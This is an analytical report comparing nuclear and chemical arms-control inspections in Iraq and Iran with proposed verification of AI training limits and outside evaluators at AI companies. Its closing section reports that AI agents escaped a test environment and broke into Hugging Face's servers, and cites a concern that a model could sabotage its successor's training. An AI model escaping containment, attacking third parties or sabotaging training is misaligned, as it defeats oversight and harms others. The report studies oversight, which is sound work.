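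On 29 October 1997 Iraq ordered the Americans on UNSCOM's teams to leave, accusing them of spying. Two weeks later the Security Council responded by imposing a travel ban on officials who obstructed inspections, and Iraq expelled the Americans the next day, 13 November. UNSCOM then withdrew most of its other inspectors because it would not let Iraq select them by nationality. Russia negotiated the inspectors' return, and the Americans were back after eight days. During the stand-off Iraq moved some monitored equipment out of view of the cameras. It said it was protecting the equipment from air strikes, which the United States was considering.

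The final break took longer. Iraq stopped cooperating with new searches in August 1998 and with UNSCOM altogether on 31 October. It backed down two weeks later, when American bombers were already on their way. UNSCOM's chairman reported on 15 December that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The next day the UN withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, 46 days after Iraq ended cooperation. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return, and many accounts wrongly say that it expelled them that December.

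UNSCOM never went back. From January 2000 Iraq allowed a small IAEA team to visit once a year to check a store of declared uranium, but these visits revealed almost nothing about the rest of the country. Foreign intelligence agencies had relied heavily on the inspectors, and a US Senate committee found in 2004 that after 1998 American agencies had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on its weapons programmes. In October 2002 the American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

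Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors in September 2002, under threat of invasion. UNSCOM's successor and the IAEA began inspections on 27 November, after a gap of three years and eleven months, and carried out several hundred before leaving in March 2003. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and had about seventy destroyed, but they found no stockpiles. On 7 March the IAEA's director general reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

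Reconstructing the past was harder. Hans Blix, who led the other inspectors, told the Security Council in January that Iraq's papers left about 6,500 chemical bombs unaccounted for. In February he warned against concluding that such weapons existed just because Iraq could not account for them. The invasion began on 20 March, so the harshest response to Iraq's obstruction came when inspectors could again visit the sites they asked to see. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the occupied country, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not started a programme to replace it. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions.

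### Iran since February 2021

Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops on 23 February 2021, when Iran withdrew the extra rights it had granted under the JCPOA. The IAEA negotiated a stopgap under which its cameras would keep recording, and Iran would hold the recordings and release them if the United States lifted its sanctions. Iran never released them. Western governments prepared a critical resolution for the IAEA's Board in March 2021, then dropped it to protect talks on restoring the JCPOA. Inspectors continued to visit the enrichment plants under Iran's basic safeguards agreement.

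The IAEA's Board of Governors criticised Iran in June 2022 for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency had been asking about four such sites since 2019 (IAEA, 2024). Iran responded by removing 27 of the agency's cameras. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that if they were not replaced within three or four weeks, the agency would no longer be able to piece together its record of Iran's nuclear work. Iran let inspectors put back a few cameras in 2023, but the inspectors could not work out how many centrifuges it had built in the meantime.

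In September 2023, after Western governments criticised it at a Board meeting, Iran used its right to reject inspectors and barred several. Grossi described them as about a third of the agency's most experienced staff for Iran. Almost nine months passed before the Board asked Iran to reverse the decision. Iran had followed the procedure in its agreement, which shows that a state can do a lot of damage to inspections without breaking the rule on inspectors.

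According to Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025), the IAEA admitted in May 2025 that it had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. The lost record mainly concerned centrifuges and their parts, and inspectors were still measuring the uranium stock. The gap is serious because anyone planning a secret enrichment plant would need centrifuges that inspectors had not counted.

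#### The attacks of June 2025

The Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. The same day, Iran told the IAEA that it had a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, before the inspection took place, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped work when the attacks started and withdrew its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of the month (IAEA, 2025). The inspectors had therefore already left when Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, much as in Iraq in 1998.

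Inspectors regained some access. They visited the Bushehr power plant in late August because Russia insisted on it under its nuclear cooperation deal with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections at all declared sites. Iran's foreign minister soon said that the agreement gave inspectors no access for the moment, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran says denying UN inspectors access to nuclear sites*. On 20 November the Board demanded regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day.

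Iran still let inspectors into undamaged sites. By 27 February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 at least once, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The thirteenth was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. For the bombed sites, Iran provided neither access nor the written reports its safeguards agreement requires.

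The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the partial recovery ended. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records only one inspection, at Bushehr, between then and early June. Later in June the Board again demanded access and a full account of the uranium, with 21 votes in favour, according to Newsday.

The Board then voted on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This was 15 months after the non-compliance finding and 14 months after Iran's law suspending cooperation. In a joint statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), four Western powers said the Board had put off this step at five meetings to give Iran time to change course. The last such report, in 2006, led to a series of UN sanctions. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA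 Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Council action is unlikely this time because Russia and China opposed the referral and each has a veto.

#### What the inspectors no longer know

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% on 13 June 2025, the figure most often quoted. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of it, and the agency estimated the rest from Iran's statements and the past output of its plants. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form that a bomb needs, as the amount at which it can't rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. At 60%, Iran's stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half times that amount. Iran would still have to enrich it further for a typical weapon.

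The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of even one such quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It told Iran at the end of July 2025 that the check was overdue. By late November 2026, more than 17 months had passed since the attacks began.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the IAEA's evidence into what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other material such as open sources. Analysts compare the three to catch mistakes and lies. For Iran's bombed sites, only the last kind is left. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they can't show what the vehicles were carrying. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants, according to La Nouvelle Tribune (2026). Images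 are fairly good evidence for that, because rebuilding a known site is hard to hide. Analysts can learn much less from them about a few hundred kilograms of uranium, or about the fourth enrichment plant, whose exact location the IAEA still doesn't know.

Inspectors might recover some of this knowledge quickly if they returned. If they found close to 440.9 kilograms in sealed containers, they could confirm most of the old estimate by measuring the material. If they found only 300 kilograms, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble, had been scattered by the bombing, or was in a workshop somewhere. Centrifuge production during the missing years would be even harder to reconstruct, because inspectors can't count machines that Iran doesn't show them.

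By late November 2026 little had changed. Inspectors had returned to Bushehr in September but had gone nowhere else, according to Arab News. In a report that month the IAEA called the attacks unprecedented and proposed a gradual return, but said it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the Board on 19 November.

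#### Two accounts of the cause

Iran blames the attackers. Gharibabadi said they had bombed inspected facilities, disrupted the checks and then used the disruption as a pretext for a resolution, according to Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance*. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that holding his country responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) adds that Iran passed its law in 2025 because of safety concerns and because the IAEA hadn't condemned the attacks. Iran also argues that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

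Britain, France, Germany and the United States blame Iran. They accept that safety concerns have affected inspections, but in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) they cite the IAEA's view that no technical or safety reason now prevents access. They also say a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In February 2026, Grossi likewise told Iran that it could not make cooperation conditional on an end to threats.

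The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The non-compliance finding came a day before the bombing, so the bombing can't have caused it. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the finding concerned the uranium traces rather than the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the loss of access, but the IAEA's own chronology dates it to June 2025.

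Iran has a better case on the loss of access. Inspectors were working in the enrichment plants until the attacks began, and most undamaged sites had reopened before the second round of attacks. Its case is weaker on the written reports, which it could send without admitting anyone. Danger to inspectors doesn't explain why it withheld the reports, although one giving the uranium's location would also help anyone planning another attack.

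Iran had also been reducing inspectors' access for more than four years before the first bombing, usually in response to sanctions or criticism. It responded to the Board's criticism in 2022 by removing 27 of the inspectors' cameras, and to the Board's resolution in November 2025 by ending the Cairo agreement. A censure with no real penalty may therefore be worse for inspectors than saying nothing, although saying nothing in 2021 did not restore their access either.

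### Is exclusion evidence of a violation?

One common argument is that a pause doesn't need perfect inspection, because a party that throws out its inspectors has set off the alarm itself. Exclusion certainly tells the other parties that they can no longer rely on the inspections. How strongly it suggests a violation depends on how much more often violators exclude inspectors than compliant states do:

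odds of a violation after exclusion = odds before × (share of violators who exclude ÷ share of compliant states that exclude).

Suppose there was a 20% chance of a violation before the exclusion, or odds of 1 to 4. If 60% of violators and 15% of compliant states would exclude inspectors, violators are four times as likely to do so, and the chance of a violation rises to 50%. If the host has just been bombed, perhaps 90% of violators and 60% of compliant states would exclude them. Violators are then only 1.5 times as likely to do so, and the chance rises only to 27%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has enough cases to estimate the real ones, but they show why exclusion can be stronger evidence of a violation in some circumstances than in others.

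In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers blocked inspectors from a specific site they had just asked to enter, and the forbidden equipment was there. North Korea's refusal in 1993 also concerned specific sites, and it came after samples had contradicted the country's declaration. A sudden refusal at a site that inspectors have good reason to ask about seems to be fairly strong evidence of a violation, though it may never lead to proof, as happened with Iraq's Ministry of Agriculture in 1992.

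A general withdrawal of cooperation is weaker evidence of a violation, especially when the state announces it during a wider dispute. Iraq withdrew cooperation in 1998 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons. It did withhold documents and later built missiles that exceeded the range limit, but these violations were far smaller than the ones foreign governments inferred. When Iran reduced its cooperation in 2021 and 2022, it was enriching uranium beyond the JCPOA's limits, but it had announced this itself, so shutting inspectors out revealed little about that violation.

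The evidence about Iran's uranium since June 2025 is still incomplete. Libnanews (2026), a Lebanese news site, points out that the IAEA's inability to verify the uranium is a failure of control, not evidence of diversion. That is right about the IAEA's finding, but Iran's refusal to disclose the uranium's location is some evidence of diversion, though weaker than it would be if Iran had not been at war.

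A state can also cheat without shutting its inspectors out, which leaves other states without that warning. Iraq hid its biological programme for four years while inspectors were in the country, and North Korea was probably working on enrichment while inspectors lived at Yongbyon. A state that does its secret work at uninspected sites has good reason to let inspectors stay, because their reports make it look trustworthy.

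Baker and colleagues propose presuming that a state which refuses inspection is hiding something. The presumption is mainly a deterrent, since a violator who could refuse without consequence would always do so. But Iraq shows its danger. By 2002 most governments assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the absence of records seemed to confirm it. Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model text avoids this problem because the Board can act when inspectors can't verify compliance, without deciding what the state has done. However, the paragraph doesn't require the Board to act, and it sets no deadline.

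#### What a similar gap could hide in a data centre

An AI agreement would need a much shorter deadline than governments have kept in practice. The table shows how much training a cluster of 10,000 H100s could do during three of these gaps, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

| Gap | Possible training | Against a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP | Against a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days: Americans out of Iraq, 1997 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 times the cap | 0.3% of the cap |
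| 14 months: Iran's 2025 law to the UN referral | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 150 times the cap | 15% of the cap |
| 3 years 11 months: no UN weapons inspections in Iraq | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 500 times the cap | 50% of the cap |

Inspectors who came back could recount the chips, perhaps against an itemised hardware list like the one Krawec proposes as an equivalent of the IAEA's nuclear inventories. A recount would help them less than it would in Iran, where it could reveal missing uranium. Training a forbidden model doesn't reduce the number of chips, and the owner can copy the model to a few disks and take it away.

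Negotiators could limit the damage by deciding in advance who holds the records. Cameras in Iran recorded for more than a year after February 2021, but Iran kept the recordings, so inspectors never learned what was on them. Data centres could send sealed logs, or at least their cryptographic hashes, to a neutral country every day. Hashes would stop the owner from rewriting old logs undetected after expelling the inspectors, though the owner could still destroy them. Full copies held abroad would survive even if the owner destroyed the originals, so inspectors would lose sight only of what happened after they left.

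## Why would a party that is complying keep inspectors out?

A government can comply with an agreement and still have good reason to bar inspectors, because inspectors close enough to catch cheating will also see other things. They might learn how a leader's bodyguards work, how few shells are in a depot, or how a company trains its best model. If the other side could use that knowledge in a later conflict, the government may be refusing access to protect itself, not to hide a violation.

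Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. They don't think fear of cheating can explain why agreements are so rare, because a complying state could let the other side inspect until it was satisfied. In their mathematical model, the two sides can always reach a deal if inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. That result assumes that enough access can make detection almost certain, which is doubtful for the lowest training caps, where inspectors would have to rule out 80 hidden chips in an entire country.

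### The two conditions

The model has a monitor, which wants a limit, and a host, which could secretly break that limit. They share benefits worth 1 unit a year. Without a deal, they may end up in a conflict, meaning a war or an arms race, which destroys part of that value. The two conditions below are Coe and Vaynman's in simpler notation, for the case where conflict would start immediately without a deal.

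| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Chance per year that the monitor detects cheating | varies |
| λ | Chance per year that cheating succeeds | 0.3 |
| k | Yearly cost of cheating | 0.1 |
| δ | Weight of next year relative to this year | 0.9 |
| T | Value of all years together, 1 ÷ (1 − δ) | 10 |
| n | What the host could get after cheating successfully | 8 |
| b₀ | What the host would get from conflict if it kept inspectors out | 3 |
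| a, b | What the monitor and the host would get from conflict with inspectors inside | 5 and 3 at first |

The transparency condition is that secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × (T − a − b) ≥ δλ(n − b) − k.

The left side is the chance that cheating is detected, multiplied by the most the host can lose, which is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict. The right side is the host's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of cheating.

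The security condition is that neither side does better by walking away:

1 + δa + δ[λn + (1 − λ)b₀] − k ≤ T.

The monitor could use what its inspectors have learned to start a conflict, and the host could expel the inspectors and start arming openly. If these two options are together worth more than the deal's total benefits, no division of those benefits will keep both sides in the deal.

More thorough inspection raises τ, which helps meet the transparency condition. But it may also raise a and lower b, because the monitor learns where the host is weak. Suppose the monitor has a 20% chance of detecting cheating without inspectors, and each increase of 10 percentage points in that chance shifts 0.2 units of the value of a conflict from the host to the monitor.

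| Chance of detection | Monitor's value from conflict | Is cheating deterred? | Is the host safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 5.6 | No | Yes, barely |
| 70% | 6.0 | No | No |
| 90% | 6.4 | Yes | No |

At a 70% chance of detection, for instance, the two sides of the transparency condition are 1.42 and 1.52, so the host still gains by cheating. The left side of the security condition is 10.35, which is more than 10, so the host is not safe either. Deterring the host takes a detection chance of at least 84%, but the host is safe only up to about 50%, so no level of access meets both conditions. If inspection gave away half as much, a 70% chance of detection would meet both. The numbers are invented, but they show that a deal can fail even though both sides would gain from it and the host has no wish to cheat on terms it could safely accept.

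Real negotiators can't calculate these thresholds. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not results from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

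### Spies among the inspectors

Iraq is the best-documented case of a state that obstructed inspectors after it had given up its forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman explain that Iraq's Special Security Office had two jobs, hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein. Inspectors had to examine the office to confirm that the programmes were over, but this would also have shown them how to get past his guards. His palaces posed the same problem, since they were big enough to hide weapons work and he lived in them. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

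The Iraqis had reason to worry, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam and was using the inspections to spy on him. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that for nearly three years the United States intermittently listened to the coded radio traffic of his innermost security forces, using equipment that inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate, had secretly installed. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that American officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the search for weapons, and denied working with UNSCOM to bring Saddam down.

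Two months later, Gellman (1999) described another operation, which American intelligence had hidden from UNSCOM. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians who installed equipment for the inspectors also put antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with banned weapons. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that the White House insisted everything it had done was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. The evidence for this operation comes from unnamed officials and classified documents, so it is weaker than the evidence for the first, which officials partly confirmed.

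Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the trade-off was Iraq's only reason for resisting thorough inspection, and that without it the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to establish, because Iraq's earliest obstruction, in 1991, did hide forbidden equipment, and Coe and Vaynman note that Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Still, senior American officials misread some of the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, although some of their own analysts had suggested that Iraq might also be protecting the regime.

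States may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspection of armies and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The cabinet feared that France, if it found out, would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In those years the great powers did limit battleships without inspectors, because spies could easily see such large ships being built. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

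Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also cite espionage as a respectable objection.

#### When the evidence is also the target

Coe and Vaynman use the same reasoning to explain a much-criticised feature of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Regular access to the bases could have shown the United States what to bomb in a later war.

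Six years after Coe and Vaynman published this argument, Israel and the United States bombed Iran, including enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting. The attackers hardly needed inspectors to find Natanz and Fordow, whose locations had been public for years. Disclosure is more dangerous now because Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium may have been moved. In Iraq, inspectors could in principle have checked a palace for weapons without recording how the guards worked. Iran can't show that it is complying without revealing where the uranium is, which is also what an attacker would need to know.

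### Technology that looks the same in civilian and military use

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how far the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need closer access to detect a violation if the uses look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets if the technology is widely used.

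Unlike a missile silo, which is easy to recognise and has few other uses, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but could not find an acceptable way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless, and the talks failed.

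Nuclear technology is an intermediate case. A civilian enrichment plant looks much like a military one, so inspectors have to go inside. But these plants are usually isolated from other activities, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why so many states accept the IAEA's inspectors, and it means the nuclear record may make people too optimistic about inspecting AI.

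Large clusters of AI chips are relatively easy to monitor, like missile silos, but have both civilian and military uses, like fermenters. Daley notes that a large cluster is easier to monitor than a biology laboratory because it is an industrial installation that needs a lot of power and cooling. But the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so its owner would reveal much more to inspectors than an enrichment plant's operator does.

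### What inspectors would learn from an AI company

The most compact secret is the model itself. A thief who copies its parameters, or weights, gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Inspectors who repeat part of the run would also have a copy, because each saved snapshot contains all the weights. Training methods are less compact but could be worth more, because a rival could use them to build the next model.

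Military work is more sensitive. To check that a run stayed under a cap, inspectors might ask which chips a state has, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley warns that the answers could show how quickly the state could mobilise its computing in a crisis, where the bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Harack and colleagues add that armed forces that depend on AI chips won't want an adversary to know where all of them are. Like the location of Iran's uranium, the chips' locations would help inspectors check compliance but would also help an adversary choose targets.

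Even limited data can reveal a lot over time. Daley's example is regular reports that contain only totals. Their timing may reveal how often a company runs experiments, and gaps may reveal how reliable its equipment is. A government could combine the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption, and store everything until better AI systems could analyse it. The host therefore has to consider what an adversary might infer in five years as well as today.

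Daley describes a vicious cycle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand more access, which confirms the first government's fear. AI that improves monitoring may speed up this cycle, because the same tools also make inspectors better at spying.

#### Do the secrets leak anyway?

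The August 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, which proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, responds to these worries by arguing that inspection would change little because rival states can already steal the companies' secrets. Staff move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, break into networks, or plant spyware in hardware before it arrives. According to the commentary, defending against a state would remain enormously difficult even after companies had fixed the obvious weaknesses.

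This reasoning is sound but limited. Harack and colleagues likewise observe that if spying can be expected to reveal everything an inspector might accidentally learn, the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets disappears. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspections don't raise the monitor's value from conflict because spying has already raised it.

But that argument requires spies to have found everything, and the commentary shows only that they can find a good deal. Spies get fragments and can't always tell which are current or genuine, whereas inspectors inside the company would see its current records continuously and could ask staff to explain them. The argument is also about trade secrets, and doesn't show that information about military workloads leaks in the same way. Governments presumably guard that information better.

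Inspection could also make sabotage easier. The commentary suggests that if either country refused or revoked access, the other could slow that country's AI work by poisoning training data or attacking its chips with malicious software. An inspector who had spent a year reading the company's code and watching its machines would know a lot about how to do this. The threat of sabotage is meant to keep the host in the agreement, but it gives the host another reason to keep inspectors out.

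A pause would reduce the immediate value of stolen training methods, since neither side could use them in a large run. They would become valuable again as soon as the pause collapsed, and whichever country was ahead when the pause began would have given away more. Daley expects a leader who believes the lead could become permanent to refuse monitoring. The commentary's argument is more likely to persuade both governments if they think any lead they have is temporary or their security is poor.

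### Letting inspectors see less

Negotiators have long tried to let inspectors confirm one fact without learning others. At the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, the United States used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman argue that such arrangements made the 1987 treaty acceptable, along with the decision to monitor only one factory on each side.

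#### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the most developed rules for inspecting a place full of unrelated secrets. If one member suspects another, it can ask for a challenge inspection at any site, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. But the state can negotiate what inspectors see, a process the treaty calls managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical tests to showing whether particular banned substances are present, or let inspectors see only a sample of rooms that they choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way.

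These rules would transfer only partly to a data centre. Inspectors can still examine the rest of a room when a missile or a machine is covered. On a computer, the secret and the evidence are often in the same files, so logging off would hide most of what an AI inspector came to see. The host state also has up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. Chemical weapons can leave traces that last much longer, but in that time 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the lowest proposed cap, or the owner could copy a forbidden model and delete the original.

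Nor is there much experience to learn from. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection.

#### Checks that reveal only the answer

Cryptographic methods are meant to do for computing what the sensor did at Votkinsk. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true, for example that a run stayed below 10²⁴ FLOP, without revealing the data behind it. Harack and colleagues propose a more general arrangement. Each data centre would contain simple verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both governments had checked would analyse the secret records and release only the result. They think governments could build this within a few years with a serious effort. For military sites that need more protection, they also describe hardware that inspectors could monitor closely without being able to locate it. Inspectors presumably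 couldn't visit such a site at short notice, so they would have to trust the hardware more.

Daley wants the host to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state. Under stated assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof limits what its own messages reveal, but an adversary could still combine the result with other intelligence. A government would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

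These methods are promising for a high cap, where inspectors might need only a few totals. They are less useful for rules about the purpose of research, which inspectors can apply only by reading and understanding the work. If a pause began before the methods were ready, it would have to rely on human inspectors, and the host would have to accept that they would learn about its work.

### Who should do the inspecting?

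A neutral inspectorate could in theory avoid the trade-off by seeing everything and reporting only whether the host had complied. According to Coe and Vaynman, this can fail if the monitor fears that the inspectorate will hide evidence of cheating, or if the host fears that spies will penetrate it. American intelligence, for example, allegedly used UNSCOM this way without its knowledge.

States have seldom chosen neutral inspectors for agreements between two countries. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. The paper came out of an online research sprint and was published by Uppsala University.

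| | Mechanisms | Carried out by the parties themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements between two states | 61 | 58 (95%) |
| Agreements among several states | 38 | about 20 (53%) |

International institutions carried out only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the 13 that involved challenges. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when states are adversaries. They recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI companies and preparing for an international inspectorate.

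The figure of nine in 13 is only weak evidence that challenge mechanisms are linked to institutions. Challenge mechanisms are concentrated in agreements among several states, where institutions carried out almost half of all mechanisms. If all 13 came from such agreements, we would expect institutions to have about six of them by chance, and a difference of three is too small to prove much. The 99 mechanisms also aren't independent, because each agreement contributes about three on average. The data cover what the agreements provided for, not how often inspections took place, whether they detected cheating, or how much they revealed to the other side.

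The bilateral figure is harder to dismiss, though it may reflect the practices of a few governments, especially Washington and Moscow, more than a general rule. If the United States and China followed the same pattern, each would send its own officials into the other's data centres, and those officials would report what they learned directly to the rival government.

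## Can an AI company refuse or remove its auditors?

In late 2026, an AI company could have shut out its auditors more easily than a government can expel nuclear inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators into their offices that autumn, but did so voluntarily. Each company chose its evaluators and decided what they could see, and either could presumably have ended the work by letting a contract lapse.

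The main penalty for refusing or removing evaluators would be bad publicity, which depends on whether the evaluators are free to tell people what happened. Much of the argument between companies and evaluators in 2026 was therefore about who controls the evaluators' reports.

### From testing models to working inside the company

AI companies used to give outside evaluators access mainly to models that were about to be released, which the evaluators tested for dangerous abilities. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR query two versions of the model and read its raw reasoning, and also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's write-up.

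Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release comes too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, says a model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by sabotaging the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo's main example is an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator, but a test of the finished model can't prevent harm that happens earlier in development.

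On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised in his essay calling for a slowdown that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise that day and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

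Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement by President Trump and leading AI executives. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters notes that the accord doesn't specify how these evaluators should conduct their reviews. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", a weaker commitment than a contract.

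The word "or" in that pledge leaves companies a lot of discretion. An auditor normally checks whether a company follows its own rules, while an evaluator might only test one model. Under Anthropic's wording, a company could probably keep its promise by choosing a friendly firm and giving it a narrow task.

### Who controls the report?

Despite their pledges, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. The companies also worried that evaluators' staff might take trade secrets to rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, which would discourage frank conversations. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time, which would be a serious restriction in a field with so few qualified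 organisations.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

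Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its account of the negotiations, but Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over at least some reports. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause could amount to a veto over publication when the evaluator is embedded in the company, because nearly everything the evaluator sees there is confidential.

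Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. METR proposed further conditions on 14 October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR wanted companies to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and evaluators to be open about redactions and limits on their access.

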